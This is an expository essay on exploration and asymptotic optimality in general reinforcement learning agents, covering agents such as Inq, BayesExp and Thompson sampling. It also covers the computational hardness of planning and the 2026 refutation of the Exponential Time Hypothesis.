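A strongly optimal agent eventually does almost as well as possible at every step. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

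An example from Leike's thesis has two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that never pays. Suppose an agent plays the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good one at all other steps. It plays the bad machine only 20 times in the first million steps, so its average shortfall goes to zero and it is weakly optimal. But whenever it plays the bad machine, its value is at least $1-\gamma$ below the best possible, or 0.1 if each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so it is not strongly optimal.

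Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, however it got there. An agent can therefore satisfy them even after its earlier actions have permanently reduced the reward it can obtain.

### Exploring for a whole horizon

Whether an agent can meet these standards depends on how far ahead its rewards count. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that contain most of the remaining discount weight. With geometric discounting, where each reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the previous one, the horizon stays the same as the agent ages. For $\gamma=0.99$, about 300 steps contain 95% of the remaining weight. With some other discount functions, the horizon grows as the agent ages.

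Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Suppose a left door always gives a reward of ½ and a right door gives 0. After some step $T$, a strongly optimal agent never again stays at the right door long enough to cover a quarter of the remaining discount weight, which is 29 steps for $\gamma=0.99$.

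A second environment is identical up to step $T$, but after that, staying at the right door for a long stretch unlocks a reward of 1 there forever. The agent sees the same percepts as in the first environment and never unlocks the reward, so its value is at most ½. Going to the right door and staying there has a value of at least ¾, so the agent's value is at least ¼ below optimal at every later step. Occasional single visits to the right door would not have helped, because the reward appears only after a whole stretch. According to Leike, the agent has to explore infinitely often for an entire effective horizon.

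Weak optimality allows this much exploration only if the horizon doesn't grow too fast. Lattimore and Hutter's example uses the weights $\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$. At step $t$, half of the remaining weight falls on the next $t$ steps, and an agent that explores for that long will have spent half of its steps so far exploring. Suppose the left door gives ½ and the right door ¼. If the agent keeps returning to the right door for stretches from some step $t$ to step $2t$, its average value repeatedly falls at least 1/64 below the optimum. If it stops, it misses the reward in an environment where such a stretch unlocks a reward of 1, and falls short by at least 1/8. No deterministic policy, computable or not, avoids both losses.

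This problem can be solved with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent searches a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step $t$, it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/t$, choosing actions at random for about $\log t$ steps. With natural logarithms, the agent explores for only about a hundred of the first million steps on average.

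These few steps are enough because the bursts eventually become longer than the horizon $h$, which stays constant. If an error in the agent's model keeps reducing its reward, following the truly best policy for $h$ steps would reveal the error. When there are two actions, a burst of coin flips matches that policy for $h$ steps with probability $2^{-h}$, which may be tiny, but the agent gets infinitely many attempts. The proof shows that acting on the final model is, on average, nearly as good as acting on the true model, but it does not show that the two models are the same.

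This agent is not computable, and no computable deterministic policy can be even weakly optimal in the same class of environments. For any such policy, there is an environment that runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 0 for the action it chooses and 1 for any other. The policy's value is always 0 there, although the best possible value is 1. Lattimore and Hutter note that this environment is about as complex as the policy, and that the world doesn't generally seem to be adversarial in this way. An environment that contains another learning agent could be an exception. For many smaller classes, the burst agent needs only an ordinary computer and a source of random numbers.

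### How a randomised agent can be strongly optimal

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those with chance events. The result does not contradict the 2011 theorem, which covers only deterministic policies.

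In the 2011 proof, the agent and the environment are both deterministic, so the whole history is fixed in advance. After some definite step, the agent makes no more long visits to the right door, and the second environment can be programmed to change after that step. A randomised agent can avoid having such a step. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, both the probability and the expected reward lost to exploring at each step go to zero. But the probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent never stops exploring. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, it explores about seven times on average.

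Inq's guarantee also requires a bounded horizon. For any small share of the remaining discount weight, some fixed number of steps must contain all but that share, however old the agent is. Geometric discounting meets this condition. If the horizon is unbounded, the distance an agent has to predict ahead might grow faster than it can learn about long-term effects. Cohen and colleagues suspected that strong optimality is impossible for such agents, but left the question open.

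Inq chooses when and how to explore by its expected information gain, which is how much it expects new data to change its beliefs. This change is measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old. If only two models remain and are equally probable, an experiment that would settle which is right has an expected gain of one bit. If one model already has a probability of 99%, the same experiment has an expected gain of only 0.08 bits.

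For every length $m$, Inq works out the most informative plan for the next $m$ steps, which Cohen and colleagues call an expedition. The plan can specify different actions for different percepts. At each step, the probability of taking the action recommended by an $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago is

$$\rho=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\}$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain the agent expected from the expedition at its start and $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities for all expeditions from adding up to more than 1. It is 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/12 for two steps and 1/36 for three. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the action that has the highest expected value according to its beliefs, as AIXI would.

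Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. It makes a new random choice at every step, so it completes a three-step expedition through these choices with a probability of at most $(1/36)^3$, or about 1 in 47,000. Choosing again at every step is important for strong optimality, even though it looks inefficient. If the agent committed to long expeditions, its value would drop sharply at the start of each one, and this would happen infinitely often.

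The rest of the proof depends on the agent having only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use a prior with finite entropy, so the agent's initial uncertainty is a finite number of bits. If it starts with 100 bits, its total expected information gain can't exceed 100 bits. The expected gain from every expedition therefore goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. When the agent would learn almost nothing from even the most informative expedition, its model must be nearly right about the results of every plan of that length. The best action according to the model is then nearly the best action in the true environment, assuming unlimited computation to find it.

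### Other ways to explore

BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore, is also guided by information gain but explores in uninterrupted blocks. In the updated version Leike describes, the agent calculates how much it could expect to learn over the next effective horizon. If this is above a threshold that falls over time, it follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step that maximises expected reward. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

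Thompson sampling explores without a measure of information. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Whenever the agent draws a model that predicts too much reward, it tests that prediction, and the model loses weight when the reward fails to appear. Since the true environment keeps some weight, the agent also keeps drawing it and learns the results of the best policy.

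Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that its expected shortfall goes to zero, for any discount function. He left open whether it is also weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues say it is. Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In Leike's counterexample, a possible reward lies two steps away from the usual path, and an agent that draws a model predicting this reward commits to both steps. After the first step, the agent's value is at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$ below the best possible, or 0.045 for $\gamma=0.9$, and the agent never stops making such excursions.

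| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst agent | At random, with probability $1/t$ | Weak, in deterministic environments | Constant |
| BayesExp | When it expects to learn more than a falling threshold | Weak | Grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | When it draws a wrong model | In mean | Any |
| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Strong | Bounded |

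An agent can also explore through optimism, acting as if the most favourable remaining model were true. If it does not receive the reward that model predicts, it can discard the model. With a finite list of deterministic models, this can happen only a finite number of times. But the class of all computable environments always contains another model that fits the history and predicts the maximum reward after some untried sequence of actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that optimism is known to give weak optimality only in a restricted set of environments.

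They also explain why simple random exploration is not enough in general. An agent that takes single random actions with probability $1/t$ may never learn about an effect that it can observe less and less often. This kind of exploration does work in a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states and in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, as long as the agent can always get back to every state. A chatbot doesn't meet this condition, because a conversation never returns to exactly the same state.

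These agents differ in how much of the world they learn to model correctly. BayesExp and Inq learn to predict the results of all actions. Thompson sampling tries only policies that are best in some model it considers plausible, and Leike points out that this leaves parts of the model wrong in some classes of environments. It still becomes optimal in mean. An agent can therefore act well without a model that is right about every action, provided that exploration has corrected the errors that would reduce its reward.

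### Compression as a reason to explore

The information gain that guides Inq equals the number of extra bits the agent's mixture would need to encode the percepts of an expedition, compared with a code based on the true model. This number is an average over the models the agent still considers possible, with each treated in turn as the true one. Inq therefore looks for data that its mixture would compress badly but that a better model would compress well.

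In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a related proposal, which gives the agent an additional reward whenever its compressor improves. The reward is the number of bits by which the improvement shortens the code for the agent's history. For example, the first thousand decimals of π take 3,322 bits to encode if they are treated as patternless. An agent that discovers a 500-bit program for them gets a reward of about 2,800 bits. It gets no reward for further digits of π.

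The exploration reward has to be for progress in compression. An agent rewarded for a short code would do best by staring at a blank wall, and one rewarded for surprising data would watch random noise, which always surprises and never becomes more compressible. Leike reports that an agent seeking high-entropy percepts has the same problem with noise, while one seeking information about its environment does not. But rewarding compression progress doesn't guarantee good action. The agent may spend its time on patterns that are easy to learn but irrelevant to its ordinary reward, so the two rewards still have to be weighed against each other.

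### Traps

Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent can satisfy both of their definitions of asymptotic optimality by entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The best policy from that state also gets 0, so the agent's shortfall is zero from then on. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give the example of an agent that kills itself at the first step, which they describe as asymptotically optimal "but not very useful".

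A stricter standard is regret, the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the beginning. Leike uses an example of Hutter's to show that no agent can keep its regret low in general. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to 0. In a second environment, the doors are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has any data, and the choice is final. Whichever door it picks, it loses a reward of 1 at every step in one of the two environments.

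Leike proved that if an environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discount function meets some mild conditions, an agent that is optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step goes to zero. An environment allows recovery if an agent that switches to the best policy late eventually does almost as well as one that followed it all along.

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with probability 1, any event accessible to a strongly optimal agent either happens or stops being accessible. This includes the agent's own destruction. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a certain computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes that no policy has a value approaching the maximum of 1.

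The first part of the proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose that in some recurring situation it tried a particular plan only 50 times. Another computable environment behaves identically until the plan has been carried out 51 times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that must succeed in every computable environment therefore has to try the plan again. The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

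The agent escapes destruction only if it loses the means to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation. The term would be misleading for a chess program, which never had those means, but it better suits an agent acting in the real world, because a person who could not possibly harm themselves could do very little.

For weakly optimal agents the theorem is slightly weaker, since destruction may remain possible in situations that become rarer and rarer. The results also apply to Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq without the assumption about maximum value, because these agents try everything anyway. The results don't specify when an agent will be destroyed. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that may assume certain actions are harmful, because such an agent isn't required to succeed in every computable environment.

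### The case for relying on the prior

An agent can instead give up asymptotic optimality and maximise expected value under its prior, as AIXI does. Such a Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it loses by exploring.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action always gives a reward of ½. The agent gives a probability of one half to the hypothesis that the second action never pays. The other half is spread over hypotheses in which it pays 1 from some step onwards, and the hypothesis that it pays from the start has a probability of ¼. If the agent tries the second action once and goes back to the first when it fails, the expected value is

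$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac34\cdot 0.9\cdot\tfrac12=0.5875$$

which is more than the ½ it would get without exploring. But suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that this action never pays is now 102/103, and the value of any later attempt is at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx 0.455$$

The agent's expected reward is now higher if it never tries the second action again. If that action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent misses out on half a point at every step from then on without noticing. Orseau, whose 2010 theorem appeared in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, calls this the "good enough effect". Cohen and colleagues consider the agent's behaviour reasonable.

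Exploring more can also lose more reward than it gains. Leike describes a set of slot machines where machine 1 pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 other machines, machine 1 pays 0.999, and the agent plays 1,000 times. A Bayes-optimal agent stays with machine 1 and earns 1 less in total than the best possible result. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, and earns about 500 less.

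The argument is stronger when exploration could be fatal. Suppose two physical theories fit all the data so far, and the only experiment that could decide between them would destroy the world if the first theory were true. The decision to run it has to depend on how probable the first theory is, which a fixed rule about how much to explore would ignore.

In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter asked why they didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimality. Michael Cohen replied that very little can be said about how much a Bayes-optimal agent will explore or learn, because "it all depends on its prior". The dogmatic prior, for example, can make almost any chosen policy Bayes-optimal. Cohen agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but said it isn't guaranteed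 to strike the right balance.

Another commenter objected that an agent in the real world can assume the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so it doesn't need such exhaustive exploration. Cohen answered that an agent facing more realistic kinds of uncertainty must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A third commenter looked for a standard between the two and found that requiring good performance across a plausible range of environments quickly leads back to maximising expected value.

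The defenders of Bayes-optimality are right that the decision to explore should depend on what the agent already has reason to believe. But safety then depends on the prior, and the agent can't test its prior about a fatal action by taking that action, so it needs information from elsewhere. In the discussion, Cohen says "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", and advises leaving it to a person or some other trusted party.

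Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2020 paper describes an agent called Mentee that follows this advice. It lets a mentor choose the next action when it expects to learn enough from doing so. If Mentee's horizon is bounded, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be an expert. Mentee may never discover a better policy that the mentor would not try.

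### How long exploration takes

All the optimality theorems so far are about limits, and Leike notes that they don't restrict what an agent does in any finite number of steps. An agent could do nothing useful for a billion years and still be asymptotically optimal. A better proof can't fix this for the class of all computable environments, because no general bound on the time needed is possible without further assumptions.

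For finite Markov decision processes there are such bounds. Leike cites a result of Auer and colleagues for environments in which every state can be reached from every other. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret of their algorithm after $t$ steps is at most

$$d\,S\sqrt{A\,t}$$

where $S$ and $A$ count the states and the actions, and $d$ is the average travel time, in steps, between the two states that are furthest apart. With 100 states, 4 actions and $d=10$, this is 20 million after 100 million steps, or 0.2 per step. After 10 billion steps it is 0.02 per step. The assumption about reaching every state rules out traps, so mistakes cost time but are never final.

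Another kind of bound limits the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. For an algorithm analysed by Lattimore and Hutter in 2012, this number grows roughly as

$$\frac{T}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\log\frac1\delta$$

where $T$ here is the number of possible transitions between states and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor in front of $T\log(1/\delta)$ is 100 million. Far-sighted agents need much more data, because small errors in the model add up over a long horizon.

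Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data an agent needs if it doesn't yet know what the reward will be. The agent explores for a number of episodes, each $H$ steps long, without receiving any reward. Afterwards it is given a reward function and has to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, using only the data it has collected. The same data must work for any reward function, so the model has to be accurate wherever a reward might make it matter. Their algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, times a power of $H$ and logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can do with fewer than about

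$$\frac{S^2A\,H^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes in the worst case, up to a constant.

With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expression is 400 million. If the reward function is known in advance, the required number grows in proportion to $S$ instead of $S^2$, so in this example a general-purpose model can need about a hundred times as much data as learning to do one task well. Even for a general-purpose model, states that no policy is likely to reach need little exploration, because errors there can hardly affect the value of any policy.

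## How hard it is to find the best action in a known model

Suppose an agent has explored enough that its world model gives the right probabilities for every sequence of actions. The expectimax formula then determines the best action, but the agent still has to calculate it. In some environments this takes a fraction of a second. In others, the best known methods are little faster than trying every possibility, and for a few kinds of environment, mathematicians have proved that every method is slow or that no method exists.

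### The size of the tree

With 4 actions and 10 possible percepts, the expectimax tree has 40 branches per step. A 10-step tree has $40^{10}$ (about $10^{16}$) leaves, one for each possible future. A computer that evaluates a billion leaves per second would need about four months to choose a single action. For 20 steps, it would need about 3.5 million billion years.

Even so, expectimax takes far less computation than testing every policy. A policy for 10 steps must specify an action for the start, for each of the 10 possible first percepts, for each of the 100 possible pairs of percepts, and so on. That makes 1,111,111,111 decisions and $4^{1{,}111{,}111{,}111}$ policies. Expectimax can make each decision separately, because the best action after one percept doesn't depend on what the agent would do after another. It also needs little memory, since it can go through the branches one at a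 time and keep only the best results so far.

A planner can avoid far more computation if different histories lead to the same situation. Suppose the environment is a Markov decision process with 100 states, and the agent can always tell which state it is in. The planner works out the best action in each state with one step left, then with two steps left, and so on back to the present. For 10 steps, 4 actions and up to 100 possible next states, this takes about 400,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a millisecond.

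This method, called dynamic programming, needs a list of the states, and a short model can have a very large number of them. A machine with 50 on/off switches has $2^{50}$ states, about a million billion, even if its rules fit on a page. If the state is the complete history, as in Hutter's framework, no two branches of the tree reach the same state. The planner can then merge branches only if it finds histories that are equivalent.

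### A lock that is easy to predict and hard to open

A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. A computer can calculate the hash of a short input in about a microsecond or less. But nobody knows how to find an input with a given hash much faster than by trying one input after another.

Suppose the maker of a lock chooses a 64-bit key at random and prints the key's hash on the lock. An agent enters one bit at each of 64 steps, then receives a reward of 1 if the hash of its input matches the printed hash and 0 otherwise. A short program that contains the hash function and the printed hash is a perfect model of this lock, because it correctly predicts the reward for every input.

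There are $2^{64}$ possible keys, about $1.8\times10^{19}$, and the agent has to try half of them on average. At a billion keys per second, the search takes about 290 years. Each additional bit doubles that time but barely lengthens the model.

Better compression would not help. The model plus one short instruction, "Try every key in order and print the one that matches", fully describes the key. So someone who has the model already has almost all the information about the key, if information is measured by the length of the shortest program. They lack the time to run the program, and code length doesn't measure running time.

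No one has proved that hash functions are hard to invert. A general proof would also settle whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. But theorists can prove that some planning problems are at least as hard as a large class of other problems for which no one has found a fast solution.

### A decision process made from a logic puzzle

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that also belongs to NP is NP-complete. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

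3-SAT is an NP-complete problem. The input is a logical formula made of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, explains that trying every assignment of $n$ variables takes $2^n$ steps. Monien and Speckenmeyer published an algorithm in 1985 that reduces the base from 2 to the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables, this cuts the number of steps from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{21}$, ignoring a factor for the length of the formula, but the number still grows exponentially with $n$.

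Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, turned 3-SAT into a Markov decision process. A state consists of a formula with $n$ variables and $n$ clauses, a current assignment of the variables, and a counter $k$. The counter starts at 0 and every variable starts as false. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and what they do depends on the counter:

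| Counter | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | give up: the counter jumps to $n+2$ | continue: the counter goes to 1 |
| $1$ to $n$ | set variable $k$ to false | set variable $k$ to true |
| $n+1$ | reward 1 if every clause is true, otherwise 0 | the same |
| $n+2$ to $2n+1$ | wait | wait |
| $2n+2$ | reward 0.5 | the same |

Every run lasts $n+2$ steps. An agent that continues sets the variables one by one and reaches $n+1$ at the last step, while an agent that gives up only waits and reaches $2n+2$.

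For example, a formula might have three variables and the clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$", "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" and "not $x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". The agent can continue by taking action 1, then set $x_1$ to false, $x_2$ to true and $x_3$ to false, and collect a reward of 1 at the fifth step. If no assignment made all the clauses true, the agent would get at most 0 by continuing, so it should give up and take 0.5. Action 1 is therefore the best first action exactly when the formula has a solution, so a procedure that always found the best first action would solve 3-SAT.

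The model, by contrast, is very simple. Feng and Zhong prove that circuits in the class AC⁰ can compute both the next state and the reward. The number of gates in these circuits grows polynomially with $n$, but their depth stays constant. The reward circuit checks all the clauses at once and combines the results in a single gate. The next-state circuit changes at most one variable and updates the counter. With 300 variables, a run takes 302 steps and can be simulated almost instantly, but there are about $2\times10^{90}$ assignments.

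Finding the best action is hardest at the beginning of a run. At the last step, the best possible value is just the reward, which the model gives directly. Feng and Zhong also extend the theorem to processes with chance events and to every other NP-complete problem. In the general case, each action chooses a branch of a non-deterministic Turing machine, an abstract computer that may have several permitted next moves.

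They conclude that a neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomially growing width can compute the model but not the optimal policy or its value, assuming that certain complexity classes differ, as most experts believe. This limits how far an agent can replace planning with a single pass through such a network, for example by predicting its best action.

Finding the best action can also be much easier than predicting its value. In another of Feng and Zhong's processes, the state contains a logic circuit, and each action calculates the output of one gate. The agent receives a reward if the circuit's final output is 1. A good policy is to calculate each gate once its inputs are available. A shallow circuit can represent this policy, but predicting whether the reward will arrive requires evaluating the whole circuit in the state. That problem is P-complete, meaning it is among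 the hardest in P, and parallel computation probably can't speed it up much.

Feng and Zhong compare the fixed formula to road conditions, and the variables to the parts of a car that an agent controls. The comparison makes the format seem natural, but it isn't evidence that real road conditions correspond to hard formulas. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and programs for 3-SAT and related problems often solve industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables. The theorem implies that no fast method can find the best action in every correct model, unless P equals NP. It doesn't establish how often an agent will meet a model in which the best action is hard to find.

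### What the planner has to work with

Classical results on planning differ mainly in how the planner receives the model and what the agent can observe. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Given a complete table of the states, actions, probabilities and rewards, a planner can find the policy with the highest discounted or long-run average reward in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is P-complete.

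The 3-SAT process does not contradict this result, because its table of states would be exponentially long. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the table can still take time exponential in the length of a short program that generates the table. A compressed model is therefore a harder input than the table, although it contains the same information.

Even when the model is given as a table, planning for a fixed number of steps can be hard if that number is very large. Dynamic programming has to work through the steps one by one, and a number that fits on one line can have a hundred digits. Pla and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that this version of the problem is EXPTIME-hard. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its hardest problems are provably not in P.

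Hidden information makes planning harder again. A robot may have an exact map of a building without knowing where in the building it is. Its best action depends on how probable each location is, which depends on everything it has seen and done, so the planner must again search a tree of histories. For a limited number of steps, such problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning that they are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. With an infinite horizon, planning under partial observability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. World models like those in AIXI's mixture can include such hidden states.

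Planning can be hard even without hidden information, as in chess. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an $n\times n$ board, with correspondingly more pieces and no fifty-move rule, is EXPTIME-complete. Deciding who wins from a given position therefore takes exponential time in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP. But the theorem is about how the time grows with the board, so it gives no lower limit for ordinary chess, which has a finite number of positions. Programs play ordinary chess well by searching a small, carefully chosen part of the game tree.

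An agent can also plan with a simulator, a program that produces a random next state and reward for any state and action it receives. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng introduced a method for this, called sparse sampling, in 1999. For each action, the planner samples $C$ next states instead of averaging over every possible one, then does the same from each sampled state. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps of look-ahead, it makes about $(AC)^H$ calls to the simulator. This doesn't depend on the number of states, so the method works even if there are infinitely many.

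The number of calls sparse sampling makes to the model doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the planner has to look 44 steps ahead before the remaining rewards are worth less than 0.1 in total. With 4 actions and 5 samples of each, that takes $20^{44}$ calls, or about $10^{57}$.

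Kearns and colleagues also proved that a planner that can only run the simulator must, in the worst case, call it a number of times exponential in the horizon $H$. A reward may lie at the end of one sequence of actions among $2^H$, and trying other sequences gives no hint about which one it is. The proof needs no unproved assumption, because the planner can't inspect the simulator's code. A planner that can read the code might find a shortcut, for example if the code contains the rewarded sequence.

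### Enough data, too little time

Learning good behaviour can require very different amounts of data and computation. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) studied environments where learning ought to be easy. There are only two or three actions, their results are predictable, and each situation has $d$ known numbers, called features. The highest achievable value in each situation is a weighted sum of its features, with the same unknown weights everywhere, and a similar formula holds for the value of each action.

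An agent in such an environment has only $d$ weights to learn, and earlier research had shown that a number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough, no matter how many states there are. But Kane and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a good policy unless NP equals RP, which most experts consider about as unlikely as P equalling NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time if they may sometimes wrongly answer "no" but never wrongly answer "yes".

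The proof starts with a 3-SAT formula that has at most one solution. Each state corresponds to an assignment of the variables, and the agent sees a clause that the assignment makes false. It has to flip one of the clause's three variables. Since the solution makes the clause true, at least one of these variables has a different value in the solution, and flipping that variable brings the agent one step closer to the solution.

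The agent gets a large reward for reaching the formula's solution. If it runs out of steps first, its expected reward is so small that a polynomial-time algorithm will almost certainly receive only zeros. The rewards can still be arranged so that the values are weighted sums of a manageable number of features. A good policy finds the solution, so an algorithm that computed good policies quickly could also solve the formula quickly.

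The problem in this theorem remains hard even though the algorithm can query the reward, next state and features for any state and action. It also remains hard when the algorithm only has to come within 0.25 of the best possible value, which is at most 1.

Pla and colleagues found a case in which better information makes planning harder. Their agent knows the probabilities in an ordinary Markov decision process. Before each action, it also learns how chance would affect the outcome, much as a driver does from live traffic data. With a one-step look-ahead, it sees which state each action would lead to this time, and with two steps, it sees the result of every sequence of two actions.

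A planner can use one step of look-ahead optimally in polynomial time, but for any fixed look-ahead of two or more steps the problem is NP-hard. The planner has to prepare for every forecast it might receive. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are up to $10^4$ combinations of a current state and a one-step forecast. A two-step forecast also covers the 9 possible pairs of actions, so there are up to $10^{13}$ combinations.

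The agent could ignore the forecasts and plan as usual in polynomial time. It would do no worse than before, but it would miss the extra reward that the forecasts make possible. Pla and colleagues conclude that, if P ≠ NP, fast controllers that repeatedly plan a short distance ahead must sometimes fall short of the optimum.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP are different, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem, but some algorithms could still be much faster than exhaustive search. For 10,000 variables, an algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps would need $2^{100}$ steps, while exhaustive search would need $2^{10{,}000}$. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that for some constant $\varepsilon>0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in $O(2^{\varepsilon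 n})$ steps. Researchers then used it to derive more precise lower bounds for many other problems, including some in planning.

In October 2026, AI systems proved that the hypothesis is false. OpenAI published *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false* on 26 October alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that outside experts would help to interpret. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gave a second proof the next day. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. This second proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

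Both algorithms count the solutions of a formula, which is harder than deciding whether there is one. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, they do so in time

$$2^{\,O\left(n\,\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}$$

The fraction goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $\varepsilon n$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. But the fraction falls slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is 0.97 for a million variables, 0.66 for $2^{100}$ variables and 0.13 for $2^{10{,}000}$.

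Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables, each of which shares some bits with every other table. It evaluates the network by merging groups of tables and applying the same procedure to the result. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that each level squares the number of tables but reduces the relevant exponent only by a constant factor. Four levels would turn 4 tables into more than 4 billion.

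Neither algorithm is of practical use. Using OpenAI's own parameters, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best running time simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The version in the main text does the same up to about $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

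Majdoddin did a similar calculation for Anthropic's algorithm, comparing it with the best earlier methods instead of exhaustive search. On formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original version starts to outperform them at about $2^{33858}$ clauses, and his improvements reduce this to about $2^{420}$. On general formulas, even the improved version needs an estimated $2^{8.6\times10^9}$ variables to outperform them. He also estimates that no algorithm of the same general design can gain any advantage on general formulas with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables. Written as a 3-SAT formula, the 64-bit lock would have perhaps a hundred thousand variables, so the algorithm makes it no easier to open.

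The refutation does remove the basis of some theorems about planning. Besides their main result, Kane and colleagues had proved that finding a good policy takes more than

$$d^{\,O(\log d/\log\log d)}$$

steps if the Exponential Time Hypothesis also holds for algorithms that use random choices. That assumption is now false too, because an algorithm without random choices is a special case. The theorem is still formally correct, but it no longer supports a lower bound.

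Kane and colleagues showed by reduction that a planner this fast would solve 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution and $v$ variables in $2^{O(v/\log v)}$ steps. The new algorithms are slower, since $\sqrt{\log v}$ grows more slowly than $\log v$. Such a planner would therefore still be a breakthrough in solving logical formulas, though there is less reason than before to think it impossible.

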